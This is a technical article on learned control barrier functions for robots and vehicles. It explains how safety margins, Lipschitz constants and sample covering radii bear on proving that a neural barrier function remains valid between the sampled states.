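# Safety margins for learned barrier functions

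## Learned barrier functions and the states between the samples

A barrier function is a scalar function of a system's state (for a car, its position, heading and speed) that marks out a region in which a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Engineers use barrier functions to supervise cars, drones and walking robots. An ordinary controller chooses an action, and a small optimisation program corrects it if it would take the system out of the region. For simple systems, engineers can compute the barrier function and prove that it is valid. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, using a finite set of sampled states. But safety depends on every state the system may pass through, including those between the samples. A safety margin is a stricter requirement at the samples, meant to cover the states between them.

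### What a barrier function has to satisfy

When a car approaches a parked lorry, the states in which the two touch are unsafe. In many other states, a collision is already unavoidable because the car is too close and too fast to brake or steer away. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* that a collision-free region is therefore not necessarily safe, because near its edge there may be no control that turns the system back. A barrier function has to exclude the states that lead unavoidably to collisions as well as the collisions themselves.

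Most of the literature works with systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control, which comes from a set U of allowed controls (the steering and braking the car can actually deliver). The term f(x) describes how the state would drift with no control at all, and g(x) how the control acts on it. Let X be the domain of states under study, S the states that the designer labels safe in advance, and O the states labelled unsafe. The barrier function h must first meet two level conditions:

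h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in S,

h(x) < 0 for every x in O.

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the certified set. S and O together need not cover the whole domain, and these two conditions do not determine the sign of h at states outside both sets.

The third requirement is the derivative condition. When the system is at x and the controller applies u, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. For every x in X there must be some u in U with

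∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κ(h(x)),

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. This is the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out in their survey of the field. Deep inside the certified set h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly: the car may drive towards the lorry. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at the edge, where h = 0, the rate is zero. An older version demanded that h never fall at all. Ames and colleagues reject that as stronger than necessary, and in the picture it is easy to see why, since a car under such a rule could never give up any of the clearance it started with.

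Any controller that respects the derivative condition makes the certified set invariant, meaning that the system never leaves the set once it starts inside. The argument is shortest when κ(h) = ch for a positive constant c. Then h falls no faster than exponential decay, so at time t

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−ct),

and a quantity that starts at or above zero and decays no faster than this never becomes negative. For other choices of κ, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, reach the same conclusion through the comparison lemma, a standard result that bounds the solution of a differential inequality by the solution of the matching equation. The level conditions then make the invariance worth having. The certified set contains S and has no state in common with O, so a car that starts in S never reaches the lorry. It also follows that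 h must be negative at the hopeless states, although nobody labelled them. If h were non-negative at one of them, the car could stay clear of the lorry for ever from there, which contradicts the state's being hopeless.

The guarantee requires the controller to vary continuously with the state (strictly, to be Lipschitz continuous, a term defined below). The proof that Ames and colleagues use also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the edge of the certified set, but Robey and colleagues note that the comparison lemma, with a suitably smooth κ, removes this requirement. If the derivative condition also holds outside the certified set, a system that noise or a modelling error has pushed over the edge drifts back, because h is negative there, so −κ(h) is positive and h must rise.

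### The filter

A barrier function does not drive the car. Some other controller proposes a control π(x), chosen for speed or comfort or whatever the task requires, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest control that satisfies the derivative condition:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κ(h(x)).

Since u enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint at each state is a single linear inequality in u. If linear inequalities also describe U, the filter is a quadratic program (a squared distance minimised under linear constraints), which solvers can handle fast enough to run at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with actuator limits.

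If U has no limits, the answer has a closed form. Let s = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) + κ(h(x)) be the slack that the proposed control leaves. If s ≥ 0, the filter leaves π(x) unchanged. If s < 0, it adds the vector (|s|/‖a‖²)a, where a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) is the direction in control space that raises h fastest. This addition is just large enough to bring the slack to zero. In the car, the filter does nothing on an open road, and close to the lorry it brakes only as hard as the condition requires.

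All of this assumes that h is valid, meaning it meets all three conditions at every state of the domain. If the derivative condition fails at some state, the quadratic program has no solution there, and the filter has nothing to return. If a level condition fails on part of O, the filter may steer the car into the lorry even though every constraint appears to be satisfied.

### From algebraic proofs to networks

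Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics of invariance to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h does not decrease along the motion at the set's boundary. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) developed the use of such functions as safety proofs for engineered systems. Its certificate B has the opposite sign (B = −h) and verifies a system whose controller is already in place. The system is safe because every trajectory starts where B ≤ 0, B cannot rise through zero, and B is positive at every unsafe state.

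They contributed both a definition of B and a way to find it. They take systems whose equations are polynomials and whose regions are defined by polynomial inequalities, and write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. They then look for coefficients that make a polynomial derived from each condition a sum of squares of other polynomials. A sum of squares is never negative, so one algebraic identity proves that the condition holds at every state, without sampling. When the conditions are convex, the search is a semidefinite program, a well-understood kind of convex optimisation. The less restrictive, non-convex conditions require an iterative search.

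Prajna and Jadbabaie expected the method to scale better than many of its rivals, because for polynomials of fixed degree the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. In practice, the method soon ran into computational limits. *Safety Verification of Controlled Advanced Life Support System Using Barrier Certificates* applied it to a carbon dioxide removal unit with ten state variables and six operating modes, and discusses at length how difficult the computation is for a system that size. Two decades after the original paper, Wang and colleagues still describe sum-of-squares methods as scaling poorly with dimension.

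Neural networks can approximate very general functions and do not need polynomial dynamics. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues published what they believed to be the first barrier certificates in neural network form. Later work has moved to higher dimensions. In *CP-NCBF*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a barrier function for a four-legged robot with an eight-dimensional state, although their guarantee is probabilistic. With neural networks, the proof no longer comes with the function, so Zhao and colleagues treat the trained network as a candidate and check it with separate algebraic and logical solvers. According to Wang and colleagues, the logical solvers can handle only networks of around twenty neurons in one or two hidden layers.

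### Training on violation scores

To train a network, one first turns the conditions into numbers that measure failure. Tayal and colleagues use three violation scores:

q1(x) = −h(x), for x in S,

q2(x) = h(x) + ν, for x in O,

q3(x) = −∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u(x)) − κ(h(x)), for x in X.

A state x violates a condition if its score is positive and meets it otherwise. The tiny positive constant ν accounts for the strict inequality in the second level condition. In q3, u(x) is the control the system will actually apply, which during training is the output of the safety filter. The function h is valid if q1, q2 and q3 are at most zero at every state to which they apply.

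Nobody can evaluate the scores at infinitely many states, so training uses samples. The designer draws states xᵢ from S, from O and from the whole domain, N in all, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(1/N)·[ Σ max(0, q1(xᵢ)) + λ₁ Σ max(0, q2(xᵢ)) + λ₂ Σ max(0, q3(xᵢ)) ],

where each sum runs over the samples from the matching region and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the conditions. A sample with a positive score adds to the loss in proportion to its violation, and a sample that meets its condition adds nothing. Gradient descent lowers the loss batch by batch. If it reaches zero, every sample meets every condition that applies to it. (With a margin, the penalty starts before the score reaches zero.)

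A zero loss establishes only that the conditions hold at the samples. Infinitely many smooth functions agree at those points and differ elsewhere, so the learned function can still violate the conditions between them. The penalty on a score vanishes once the score reaches zero, so training doesn't push it any lower. A score of exactly zero will be positive a short step away in some direction, violating the condition, unless it is flat there. The derivative condition is the most vulnerable of the three because it depends on the slope of h as well as its value, and a ripple too small to change the sign of h can still tilt its gradient the wrong way. Wang and colleagues warn that after training to zero loss, this condition may fail almost everywhere in the domain.

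Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, begin with an ideal loss that penalises the worst violation over all states, so zero loss would prove the barrier valid. Computing it means solving three optimisation problems over the network's inputs at every training step, so they substitute averages over samples, and zero loss no longer proves validity. Their formula also takes the average before discarding the negative part, so a condition satisfied by a wide margin at one sample can cancel a violation at another, and zero loss does not guarantee that the conditions hold even at the samples. They state that the result needs a separate verification step. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also states that a barrier trained on soft penalties may not be valid, and proposes monitoring the barrier's value while the system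 runs.

The failure is easy to produce. Tayal and colleagues trained a network for a ground vehicle avoiding a fixed obstacle, using penalties at sampled states and no verification. The set of states it certified as safe overlapped the obstacle region. The certified sets of two other networks, whose training allowed for the error between samples, did not. The comparison covers only one slice of the state space, with the vehicle's heading held at zero, so it is evidence that such overlaps happen but little evidence of how often.

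Some methods change what the loss measures or what the network can represent so that zero loss proves safety, which it does not for an ordinary network trained on sampled states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) passes whole regions of states through the network instead of single points, computes bounds guaranteed to contain every output, and penalises the worst bound. This requires extra computation at each training step, including a new enclosure of the surface where the function is zero, and the method covers only systems without a free control input. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that zero loss certifies safety for specially built monotone networks, using the fact that a monotone function's values at two opposite corners of a box bound its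 values everywhere inside.

### Two quantities that limit the gap

We can draw conclusions about an unsampled state from the samples alone only if we know how fast the score can change and how far away the nearest sample can be.

The Lipschitz constant answers the first question. A function q has Lipschitz constant L if

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for every pair of states x and y in the region concerned. In words, q changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each score has its own constant. For q1 and q2 it is simply that of h, while for q3 it also depends on the dynamics, on the controller and on how fast the gradient of h turns, which is why Robey and colleagues ask for an h that is twice continuously differentiable. They also work with local constants, each valid only in a small ball around one sample, since a function may be steep in one corner of the domain and nearly flat in the rest.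 Measured slopes between samples do not settle the matter, because they can only show that L is at least so large. An upper bound has to come from the network's weights and the equations of the system.

The covering radius answers the second. For samples x₁, …, x_N in a domain X it is

η = the maximum over x in X of the distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ to the nearest sample xᵢ,

so that every state of the domain lies within η of some sample. Mathematicians call such a collection of samples an η-net. The distance must be the same one that appears in the definition of L, and each condition needs its own covering: samples spread densely over S are no help with q2, which concerns the states in O. A regular grid makes η easy to compute. Robey and colleagues, who learn from recorded demonstrations by an expert, go the other way round. They fix the radius first and define the domain as the union of balls of that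 radius around the recorded states, which makes the covering automatic but confines the certified set to the neighbourhood of what the expert did. In a thin layer around that union they add samples at which h must be negative, so that the certified set closes before the data run out.

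## What the margin changes: stricter training or a shifted function

A score with Lipschitz constant L can rise by at most L·η between a state and its nearest sample. A designer can allow for that rise by imposing stricter conditions at the samples during training, or by shrinking the certified set afterwards with a level shift. Both are called safety margins, but stricter training produces a different function, while a level shift only subtracts a constant from the trained one.

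### Tightened training

Here the designer picks a margin γ above zero and requires q ≤ −γ at every sample, for each score that applies there. In terms of h, this means

h(xᵢ) ≥ γ for samples in S,

h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ − ν for samples in O,

∇h(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)u(xᵢ)) ≥ −κ(h(xᵢ)) + γ for samples in X.

The margin changes max(0, q(xᵢ)) in the loss to max(0, q(xᵢ) + γ), so a sample adds to the loss until its score is γ below zero. States between the samples still add nothing to the loss, but the margin helps there indirectly, because a score of −γ at a sample can rise to zero only some distance away.

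The derivative condition depends on a control, and an unsampled state has none attached to it. Robey and colleagues, who proposed this kind of training in 2020, therefore evaluate the condition at states near each sample using the control uᵢ that the expert applied at that sample. This is enough because a barrier function needs only some allowed control that satisfies the condition at each state. A function of given steepness can reach a larger margin when the expert's motion points more directly up the gradient of h, so they want experts who show how to move away from the unsafe set. Strong actuators help for the same reason. At the edge of the certified set, where κ(h) = 0, the tightened condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least γ, and a car that can only slow down may have no control that achieves this.

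Stricter training can in principle fix violations of all three conditions, because it can change both the values of h and its slopes. Whether it does depends on the optimiser and on whether any function meets the stricter conditions.

### The level shift

A level shift replaces h with h − δ for a constant δ > 0. This shrinks the certified set from the states with h ≥ 0 to those with h ≥ δ, without retraining. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) apply this shift to a network that approximates a value function (roughly, the smallest clearance from failure that the system reaches from each state under the best controller). They note that the shift does not change the gradients.

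This is convenient, but it also limits what a shift can do. Under a given control, h − δ falls exactly as fast as h, but the maximum rate of fall that the derivative condition allows is now lower, because κ increases with its argument.

| Condition | Tightened training, at each sample | Score of h − δ, at any fixed state |
|---|---|---|
| non-negative on S | q1 ≤ −γ | q1 + δ: harder to meet |
| negative on O | q2 ≤ −γ | q2 − δ: easier to meet |
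| derivative condition | q3 ≤ −γ | q3 + κ(h) − κ(h − δ): harder to meet |

With κ(h) = ch, the increase in the last row is simply cδ.

A shift directly repairs only one kind of error, where the network has certified an unsafe state. The unverified network of Tayal and colleagues had this defect, because its certified set overlapped the obstacle. If m is the largest value of h on O, any δ above m removes the overlap. The shift also removes every other state with h between 0 and δ from the certified set, and some of these may be states that the designer had labelled safe. A shift cannot correct the slope of h, although it can exclude a region with bad slopes if h is below δ throughout that region. The derivative condition must then also hold at the states on the new edge.

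The two operations can be combined, and the table shows how large a shift a given margin allows. Suppose q3 ≤ −γ at every state and κ(h) = ch. Then h − δ still meets the derivative condition for any δ up to γ/c. If the designer has enforced the margin only at samples, q3 can be as high as −γ + Lη between them, where L is the Lipschitz constant of q3. The largest shift guaranteed to preserve the derivative condition is then (γ − Lη)/c, which is zero when γ = Lη.

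### A valid function that does not survive a shift

The smallest example has one state variable and no control:

x' = −x, with h(x) = x.

Let x be the car's distance from the lorry in metres. States with x < 0 are unsafe, and those with x ≥ 0 are labelled safe. Suppose the driver always keeps the speed in metres per second equal to x, so the car travels at 10 m/s when it is ten metres away. Then x(t) = x(0)·e^(−t), so the car keeps approaching the lorry but never touches it.

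The function h is valid because it is non-negative on the safe states, negative on the unsafe ones, and satisfies the derivative condition. Its rate of change is −x = −h, so the condition holds with equality for κ(r) = r.

Subtracting a constant δ > 0 from x gives the function x − δ, whose certified set is x ≥ δ. At the edge x = δ the function is zero, so the condition does not allow it to decrease, but its rate of change there is −δ. No other choice of κ helps, since κ(0) = 0 for every admissible κ. Every car that starts in the smaller set, at x(0) ≥ δ, reaches the edge at time ln(x(0)/δ) and then leaves. A car that starts at 2δ reaches the edge in about 0.69 seconds.

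A more permissive κ gives h some slack, but too little near the lorry for the shifted function to satisfy the condition. With κ(r) = 2r, the original function's score is x − 2x = −x, which is well below zero far from the lorry. After the shift, the score is x − 2(x − δ) = 2δ − x, so the condition holds beyond 2δ but fails everywhere between δ and 2δ.

But a car that starts at x ≥ δ still never hits the lorry, because it stays in x ≥ 0. The shift only means that the smaller set is no longer invariant. The engineer can therefore use x ≥ δ as a rule for where a car may start, but not as a constraint in the safety filter near x = δ, where the quadratic program has no solution.

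This behaviour follows from how modern barrier functions are defined. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) observe in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that the older condition, under which h never falls, makes every set of the form h ≥ δ inside the certified set invariant, while the relaxed condition does so only for h ≥ 0, as Ames and colleagues intend. Any shift would therefore be harmless under the older condition. The relaxed condition lets a car use up its clearance on the way to the lorry, so it cannot also guarantee that the car keeps a fixed part of that clearance.

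Some shifts are also harmless under the relaxed condition. To identify them, one can compute, for each level r, the fastest rate at which an allowed control can increase h at each state with h = r. If the lowest of these rates is at least zero, the controller can hold the system in h ≥ r. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023) uses a level-by-level bound of this kind to identify the invariant sets when the dynamics are known and the controls are bounded. If the driver in the example has a limited reverse gear, so that x' = −x + u with u between −1 and 1, the best achievable rate at level r is 1 − r. The shifted function is now a barrier function for every shift up to δ = 1, but not for larger shifts.

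The version without a control also shows that tightened training conditions can be impossible to satisfy. At x = 0 the car stands still, so any function h has zero rate of change there, and the tightened derivative condition becomes κ(h(0)) ≥ γ, which requires h(0) > 0. But a continuous function with h(0) > 0 is also positive at slightly negative x, which is unsafe. So if x = 0 is among the samples, no continuous barrier function can satisfy the derivative condition with a positive margin and also have the correct sign on the unsafe states, although h(x) = x is valid without a margin.

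### A margin needs a scale

Multiplying h by ten leaves the certified set unchanged, since 10h ≥ 0 exactly when h ≥ 0. If κ is linear, both sides of the derivative condition also grow tenfold, so the safety filter returns the same controls. A nonlinear κ(r) must be replaced by 10κ(r/10) to get the same result. The car behaves as before, but a function that met its conditions with a margin of 0.1 now meets them with a margin of 1.

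Scaling up a network's output can satisfy a margin without removing any violations. Suppose training without a margin ends with every score at or below −0.001. Multiplying the output layer's weights and any constant term by 100 brings every score to −0.1 or lower, and the loss for γ = 0.1 drops to zero. The new network certifies the same states and has the same violations between the samples, now a hundred times larger. A margin therefore constrains the function only when combined with a limit on its steepness. Robey and colleagues limit steepness by looking for the function of smallest norm that meets the margins and capping its Lipschitz constant. Where the cap is hard to enforce during training, they compute the constant afterwards and adjust the settings. The training loss of Tayal and colleagues has no term for steepness, so protection depends on measuring violations at fresh states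 after training.

For the level conditions, the quantity that survives rescaling is γ/L, with L the Lipschitz constant of h. It is a distance. If h(xᵢ) ≥ γ, then at any state x

h(x) ≥ h(xᵢ) − L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ γ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖,

which is non-negative as long as x lies within γ/L of the sample. Each safe sample thus vouches for a ball of radius γ/L around itself, and an unsafe sample does the same for the negative sign. Multiplying h by ten multiplies γ and L alike and leaves the ball as it was. (The radius does depend on how one measures distance between states, which takes a decision when the state mixes metres with degrees.)

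The planar example of Robey and colleagues shows how misleading the sizes of the margins are on their own. They set margins of 0.1 for the safe samples, 0.3 for the unsafe samples and 0.01 for the derivative condition. The covering radii were about 0.017 for the safe and derivative samples and 0.033 for the unsafe ones. For the margins to cover these radii, h may have a slope of at most 6 near the safe samples and must stay below 9 near the unsafe ones, and the derivative score may change by no more than 0.6 per unit of distance. The derivative margin is a thirtieth of the unsafe margin but has to cover half the distance. Robey and colleagues checked these conditions using the length of the gradient at each sample, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant but does not strictly bound it.

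The safe samples lay on three circles with radii from 0.267 to 0.333, and the learned certified set was a ring from about 0.233 to 0.4. Its inner edge is about 0.033 from the nearest safe samples and its outer edge about 0.067, both more than the 0.017 that the covering required.

Requiring margins at both safe and unsafe samples also sets a minimum distance between them. To fall from γ_safe at a safe sample to −γ_unsafe at an unsafe one, a function with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L. In the planar example, h must fall by 0.4 across a gap of about 0.167, which requires a slope of at least 2.4, within the limits of 6 and 9. Robey and colleagues drop the requirement h ≥ γ_safe at recorded states that are too close to unsafe samples to meet it. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) use the same buffer in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions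 from Safe Expert Demonstrations* and explain that it allows a smoother function but makes the invariant set smaller.

The derivative score also has different units from the level scores. If h is a distance in metres, q1 and q2 are in metres and q3 is in metres per second. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds multiplies q3 by 60 but doesn't change q1 or q2. The raw margins for h and its rate of change therefore have no common scale, although dividing the derivative margin by the Lipschitz constant of q3 gives a distance.

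### One margin, three margins, or one per sample

A uniform margin is a single γ for every condition and every state. Tayal and colleagues use one, written as ψ = −γ, and their loss penalises max(0, q − ψ) for all three scores. When they find violations after a first round of training, they retrain the network with a non-zero ψ instead of shifting the learned function, so they use the margin only to tighten training. Their small constant δ is the ν of the second score, not a shift. Kim and colleagues use the letter γ for the decay rate c in κ(h) = ch.

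A uniform margin is simple to tune, but it uses the same number for quantities in metres and metres per second. The condition that needs the largest γ determines the value for the other two. If the derivative condition needs 0.5 and the level conditions need only 0.05, a uniform margin forces h to be at least 0.5 at every safe sample and at most −0.5 at every unsafe one. With a fixed limit on the steepness of h, the buffer between safe and unsafe samples becomes ten times as wide as it would be with a level margin of 0.05.

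Per-condition margins avoid this by giving each condition its own γ, as in the work of Robey and colleagues. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) replaces the single margin in Tayal and colleagues' method with three. Its formal statement minimises the sum of the margins subject to q ≤ −γ at the samples. This is an error, because making the margins more negative only loosens the constraints, so no minimum exists. The paper's explanation makes clear that the intended margins are the smallest that make the conditions hold with high probability over each whole region. Even then, an unweighted sum counts a metre of level margin the same as a metre per second of derivative margin.

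The third possibility is a margin that varies with the state. Lindemann and colleagues mention in a footnote that each data point could have its own γ. To cover a radius of 0.02, a sample where the local Lipschitz constant is 5 needs a margin of 0.1, and one where it is 0.5 needs only 0.01. A constant margin has to be large enough for the steepest place. Before training, the designer doesn't know where the function will be steep, and the steep places can move when the margins change, so the designer has to alternate between training the function and resetting the margins.

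### Margins against other errors

The discussion so far covers only errors at unsampled states. Engineers also add margins to barrier functions to account for model error, sensor noise, wind and slow computation. All of these margins are written as a constant or a term that makes an inequality stricter, so it is easy to count one margin twice.

Lindemann and colleagues keep them apart. They assume a model F̂ + Ĝu of the dynamics with known error bounds Δ_F and Δ_G, and an estimate of the state with error at most Δ_X. At each sample they require

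∇h·(F̂ + Ĝu) + κ(h) − ‖∇h‖·(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) − C·Δ_X ≥ γ_dyn.

The term with Δ_F and Δ_G accounts for the worst dynamics that the error bounds allow. In the next term, C bounds how fast the expression before it changes with the state, so C·Δ_X accounts for errors in the state estimate. Only γ_dyn accounts for the gaps between samples.

The model-error term can be much larger than the sampling margin. For a car keeping its lane in CARLA, a driving simulator, both model-error bounds are set to 0.1 and the sampling margin, γ_dyn, to 0.01. Where the gradient has length one and the control is 0.2 (the tangent of a steering angle of about 11 degrees), the model-error term is 0.12, twelve times the sampling margin.

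Denser data lets the designer reduce γ_dyn, but reducing Δ_F requires a better model. The sampling margin γ_dyn also applies only during training. Once the function is trained, Lindemann and colleagues' controller enforces the inequality with zero on the right-hand side, but it keeps the terms for model and measurement error at every control step.

A sampling margin therefore provides no reserve against a bad model. The samples appear to have slack of γ, but the rise in the score between them may use up all of it at the worst state. Other errors can even use up part of the sampling margin. If the dynamics change with time, Lindemann and colleagues first subtract the largest possible change from γ_dyn, leaving only the remainder to cover the gaps between samples. Measurement error widens those gaps because the system's actual states differ slightly from the recorded ones.

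Disturbances can also be handled without a margin in training, by accepting a larger invariant set. Xu and colleagues show that under a sufficiently small persistent disturbance, the guarantee holds only for a set h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the disturbance. In the linear case, suppose a disturbance makes h fall faster than the condition permits by at most w. Then h falls no faster than c(h + w/c), and the system stays in h ≥ −w/c, provided the condition also holds that far outside the certified set. For the car with x' = −x, a steady push of 0.2 metres per second towards the lorry takes it towards a position 0.2 metres past the point of contact. Shifting the level by w/c would compensate for this only if the shifted function were itself a valid barrier function, and in this example it is not.

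Delay requires a margin of a different size. If the controller acts on a state that is τ seconds old and the state moves at a speed of at most v, the system has moved by up to vτ, and the derivative score under that control may have risen by up to L·v·τ. At 10 metres per second and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the car is half a metre from the position the controller uses, and sampling the states more densely does not reduce this error.

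## How large the margin must be for a worst-case proof

A violation score can rise by at most L·η between samples, so a margin of γ = L·η is enough. The proof is short and involves no probability. The hard parts are finding an L that is certain to be an upper bound and collecting enough samples to make η small.

### The inequality

Take one violation score q and the region where its condition must hold. Suppose that

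- q(xᵢ) ≤ −γ at every sample xᵢ,
- every state of the region lies within η of some sample,
- q has Lipschitz constant L on the region.

Let x be any state of the region and xᵢ its nearest sample. Then

q(x) = q(xᵢ) + (q(x) − q(xᵢ)) ≤ −γ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −γ + L·η.

If γ ≥ L·η, the right-hand side is at most zero and the condition holds at x. Since x could be any state, the condition holds throughout the region. Repeating the argument for q1, q2 and q3, each with its own region, L and η, proves that h is valid.

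Without the constant ν in q2, h could be exactly zero at an unsafe state, so γ would have to be strictly greater than L·η there.

No margin smaller than L·η works for every function with Lipschitz constant L. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample. The function −γ + L·d(x) has Lipschitz constant L, equals −γ at every sample, and reaches −γ + L·η at the state farthest from the samples. If γ < L·η, this value is positive and the state violates the condition. A particular network may still be valid with a smaller margin, but proving it requires more information than L and η.

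The argument also doesn't depend on how the function was obtained, so a designer can train on a coarse set of states and then evaluate the finished function on a much denser one. If every score on the denser set is at most −L·η, with η measured on that set, the function is valid, even though the training samples alone would not have been enough to prove it.

### Three margins and a theorem

In 2020, Robey and colleagues applied this argument to control barrier functions learned from data, and they believed theirs were the first such functions with provable safety. Jin and colleagues used Lipschitz constants the same year to check their own networks after training. Robey and colleagues apply the inequality once for each condition, with local constants. Below, L_h(xᵢ) and L_q(xᵢ) are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the derivative score in a small ball around xᵢ, η is the covering radius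 of the recorded states, and η_N is the covering radius of the unsafe samples in the thin layer around the domain.

| Required at each sample | How close the samples must be | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe | η ≤ γ_safe / L_h(xᵢ) | h ≥ 0 within η of these samples |
| h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe | η_N < γ_unsafe / L_h(xᵢ) | h < 0 throughout the layer |
| q3(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_dyn | η ≤ γ_dyn / L_q(xᵢ) | the derivative condition holds throughout the domain |

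If all three rows hold, the main theorem of Robey and colleagues gives a non-empty certified set and shows that h is a valid barrier function on the domain. The certified set contains a ball of radius η around every safe sample in the first row, and it lies inside the domain, which lies inside the region the designer regards as safe. The theorem does not determine the sign of h beyond the layer, but a system that starts in the certified set cannot cross the layer to get there.

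The third row keeps the expert's control uᵢ fixed around each sample, so L_q does not depend on how sharply a controller's output changes with the state. That dependence would make L_q larger.

Choosing the margins is circular because the designer needs L to set them, but L depends on the function that training produces under those margins. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) has the same problem even with quadratic barriers of the form xᵀPx, since it bounds L using the size of the matrix P, but computing P already requires L. Robey and colleagues use trial and error, changing the settings and retraining until all three rows hold.

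Without the limits on L, the training problem is convex when κ is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so a standard solver finds the best weights. When h is a neural network, the problem is not convex, and Robey and colleagues use penalties and gradient descent instead.

When a row fails, raising all three margins by the same factor may only rescale h and its Lipschitz constants, so that the same row fails again. Passing then requires changing the ratio between the margins, the density of the samples, or the number of safe samples that h must satisfy.

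### The planar test

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem on a small system with two state variables and two controls:

x₁' = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁,

x₂' = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂.

The states with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 are safe. The expert's data consist of 80 states on each of the three circles described earlier, along with states on paths leading towards the circles from inside and outside. The function h is a weighted sum of 200 random cosine functions, with κ(h) = h, and a convex solver finds the weights.

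At each sample, they then subtracted the local constant times the covering radius from each margin. They report that every remainder had the right sign and that h is valid on a ring with radii from about 0.133 to 0.467. The certified ring lies well inside this valid ring. In simulation, trajectories that began far outside the valid ring also converged to the certified set, which is encouraging, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

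The gradient lengths used in this check, as noted earlier, do not strictly bound the local Lipschitz constants. One can close this gap with a bound on how fast the gradient turns. If ∇h has Lipschitz constant L_∇, then no gradient in the ball is longer than

‖∇h(xᵢ)‖ + L_∇·η.

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for such a bound for their cosine functions but did not use it in the reported check. The derivative score needs the same correction, using a bound on its own second derivatives.

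The covering radius of 0.017 also looks slightly too small. The circles are 0.033 apart, and neighbouring samples on a circle are between 0.021 and 0.026 apart, so a state midway between two circles and midway between neighbouring samples is about 0.02 from the nearest sample. Using 0.02 would lower the permitted slope near the safe samples from 6 to about 5. If the domain is instead the union of balls of radius 0.017 around the samples, the ring has small holes in it. The function may well survive both corrections, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

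### The Lipschitz constant of the derivative condition

The level conditions need only the Lipschitz constant of h, written L_h below. The derivative condition takes more work. Write F(x) = f(x) + g(x)u for the velocity under the chosen control, so that

q3(x) = −∇h(x)·F(x) − κ(h(x)).

Between two states x and y, the product changes by

∇h(x)·F(x) − ∇h(y)·F(y) = (∇h(x) − ∇h(y))·F(x) + ∇h(y)·(F(x) − F(y)).

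The first term on the right comes from the turning of the gradient. If the speed ‖F‖ never exceeds v, this term is at most L_∇·v·‖x − y‖. The second comes from the change in velocity. The gradient is never longer than L_h, so if F has Lipschitz constant L_F, the term is at most L_h·L_F·‖x − y‖. With κ(h) = ch, the last part of the score adds c·L_h·‖x − y‖. Altogether,

L_q = L_∇·v + L_h·L_F + c·L_h.

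(These steps use ordinary Euclidean lengths. Other distances work too, provided the gradient is measured in the matching dual norm.)

If L_h = 2, L_∇ = 5, the speed is at most 1, L_F = 1 and c = 1, then L_q = 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. When every state lies within η = 0.05 of a sample, the level conditions need a margin above 0.1, while the derivative condition needs 0.45. A designer who sets all three margins just above 0.1 can prove that h has the right sign on the safe and unsafe states, but the derivative score could still rise to almost 0.35 between samples.

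More than half of L_q = 9 comes from L_∇, which can be large even when the function isn't steep. Adding a ripple 0.001·sin(100x₁) to the function in the example changes h by at most 0.001 and its slope by at most 0.1, but can add 10 to L_∇. In that case, L_q rises from 9 to about 19, and the margin needed for the derivative condition rises from 0.45 to 0.96.

Some networks have no finite L_∇. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common building blocks of neural networks, returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. A network of ReLUs consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and its gradient jumps at each crease. This proof therefore cannot establish the derivative condition for such a network, no matter how large the margin or how dense the samples. Robey and colleagues instead use tanh, which is smooth, in their neural networks.

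### Measuring the worst sampled score

A designer can also train first and ask afterwards what margin the function has achieved. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, write this as a scenario problem, an optimisation problem in which finitely many samples stand in for infinitely many states. They look for the smallest number ψ such that

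q1(xᵢ) ≤ ψ, q2(xᵢ) ≤ ψ and q3(xᵢ) ≤ ψ

at all the samples to which each score applies. The answer, ψ*, is simply the highest score found. They accept the function if

ψ* + L·η ≤ 0,

where L is the largest of the three Lipschitz constants. Since −ψ* is the uniform margin that the function achieves at the samples, this is the inequality γ ≥ L·η again.

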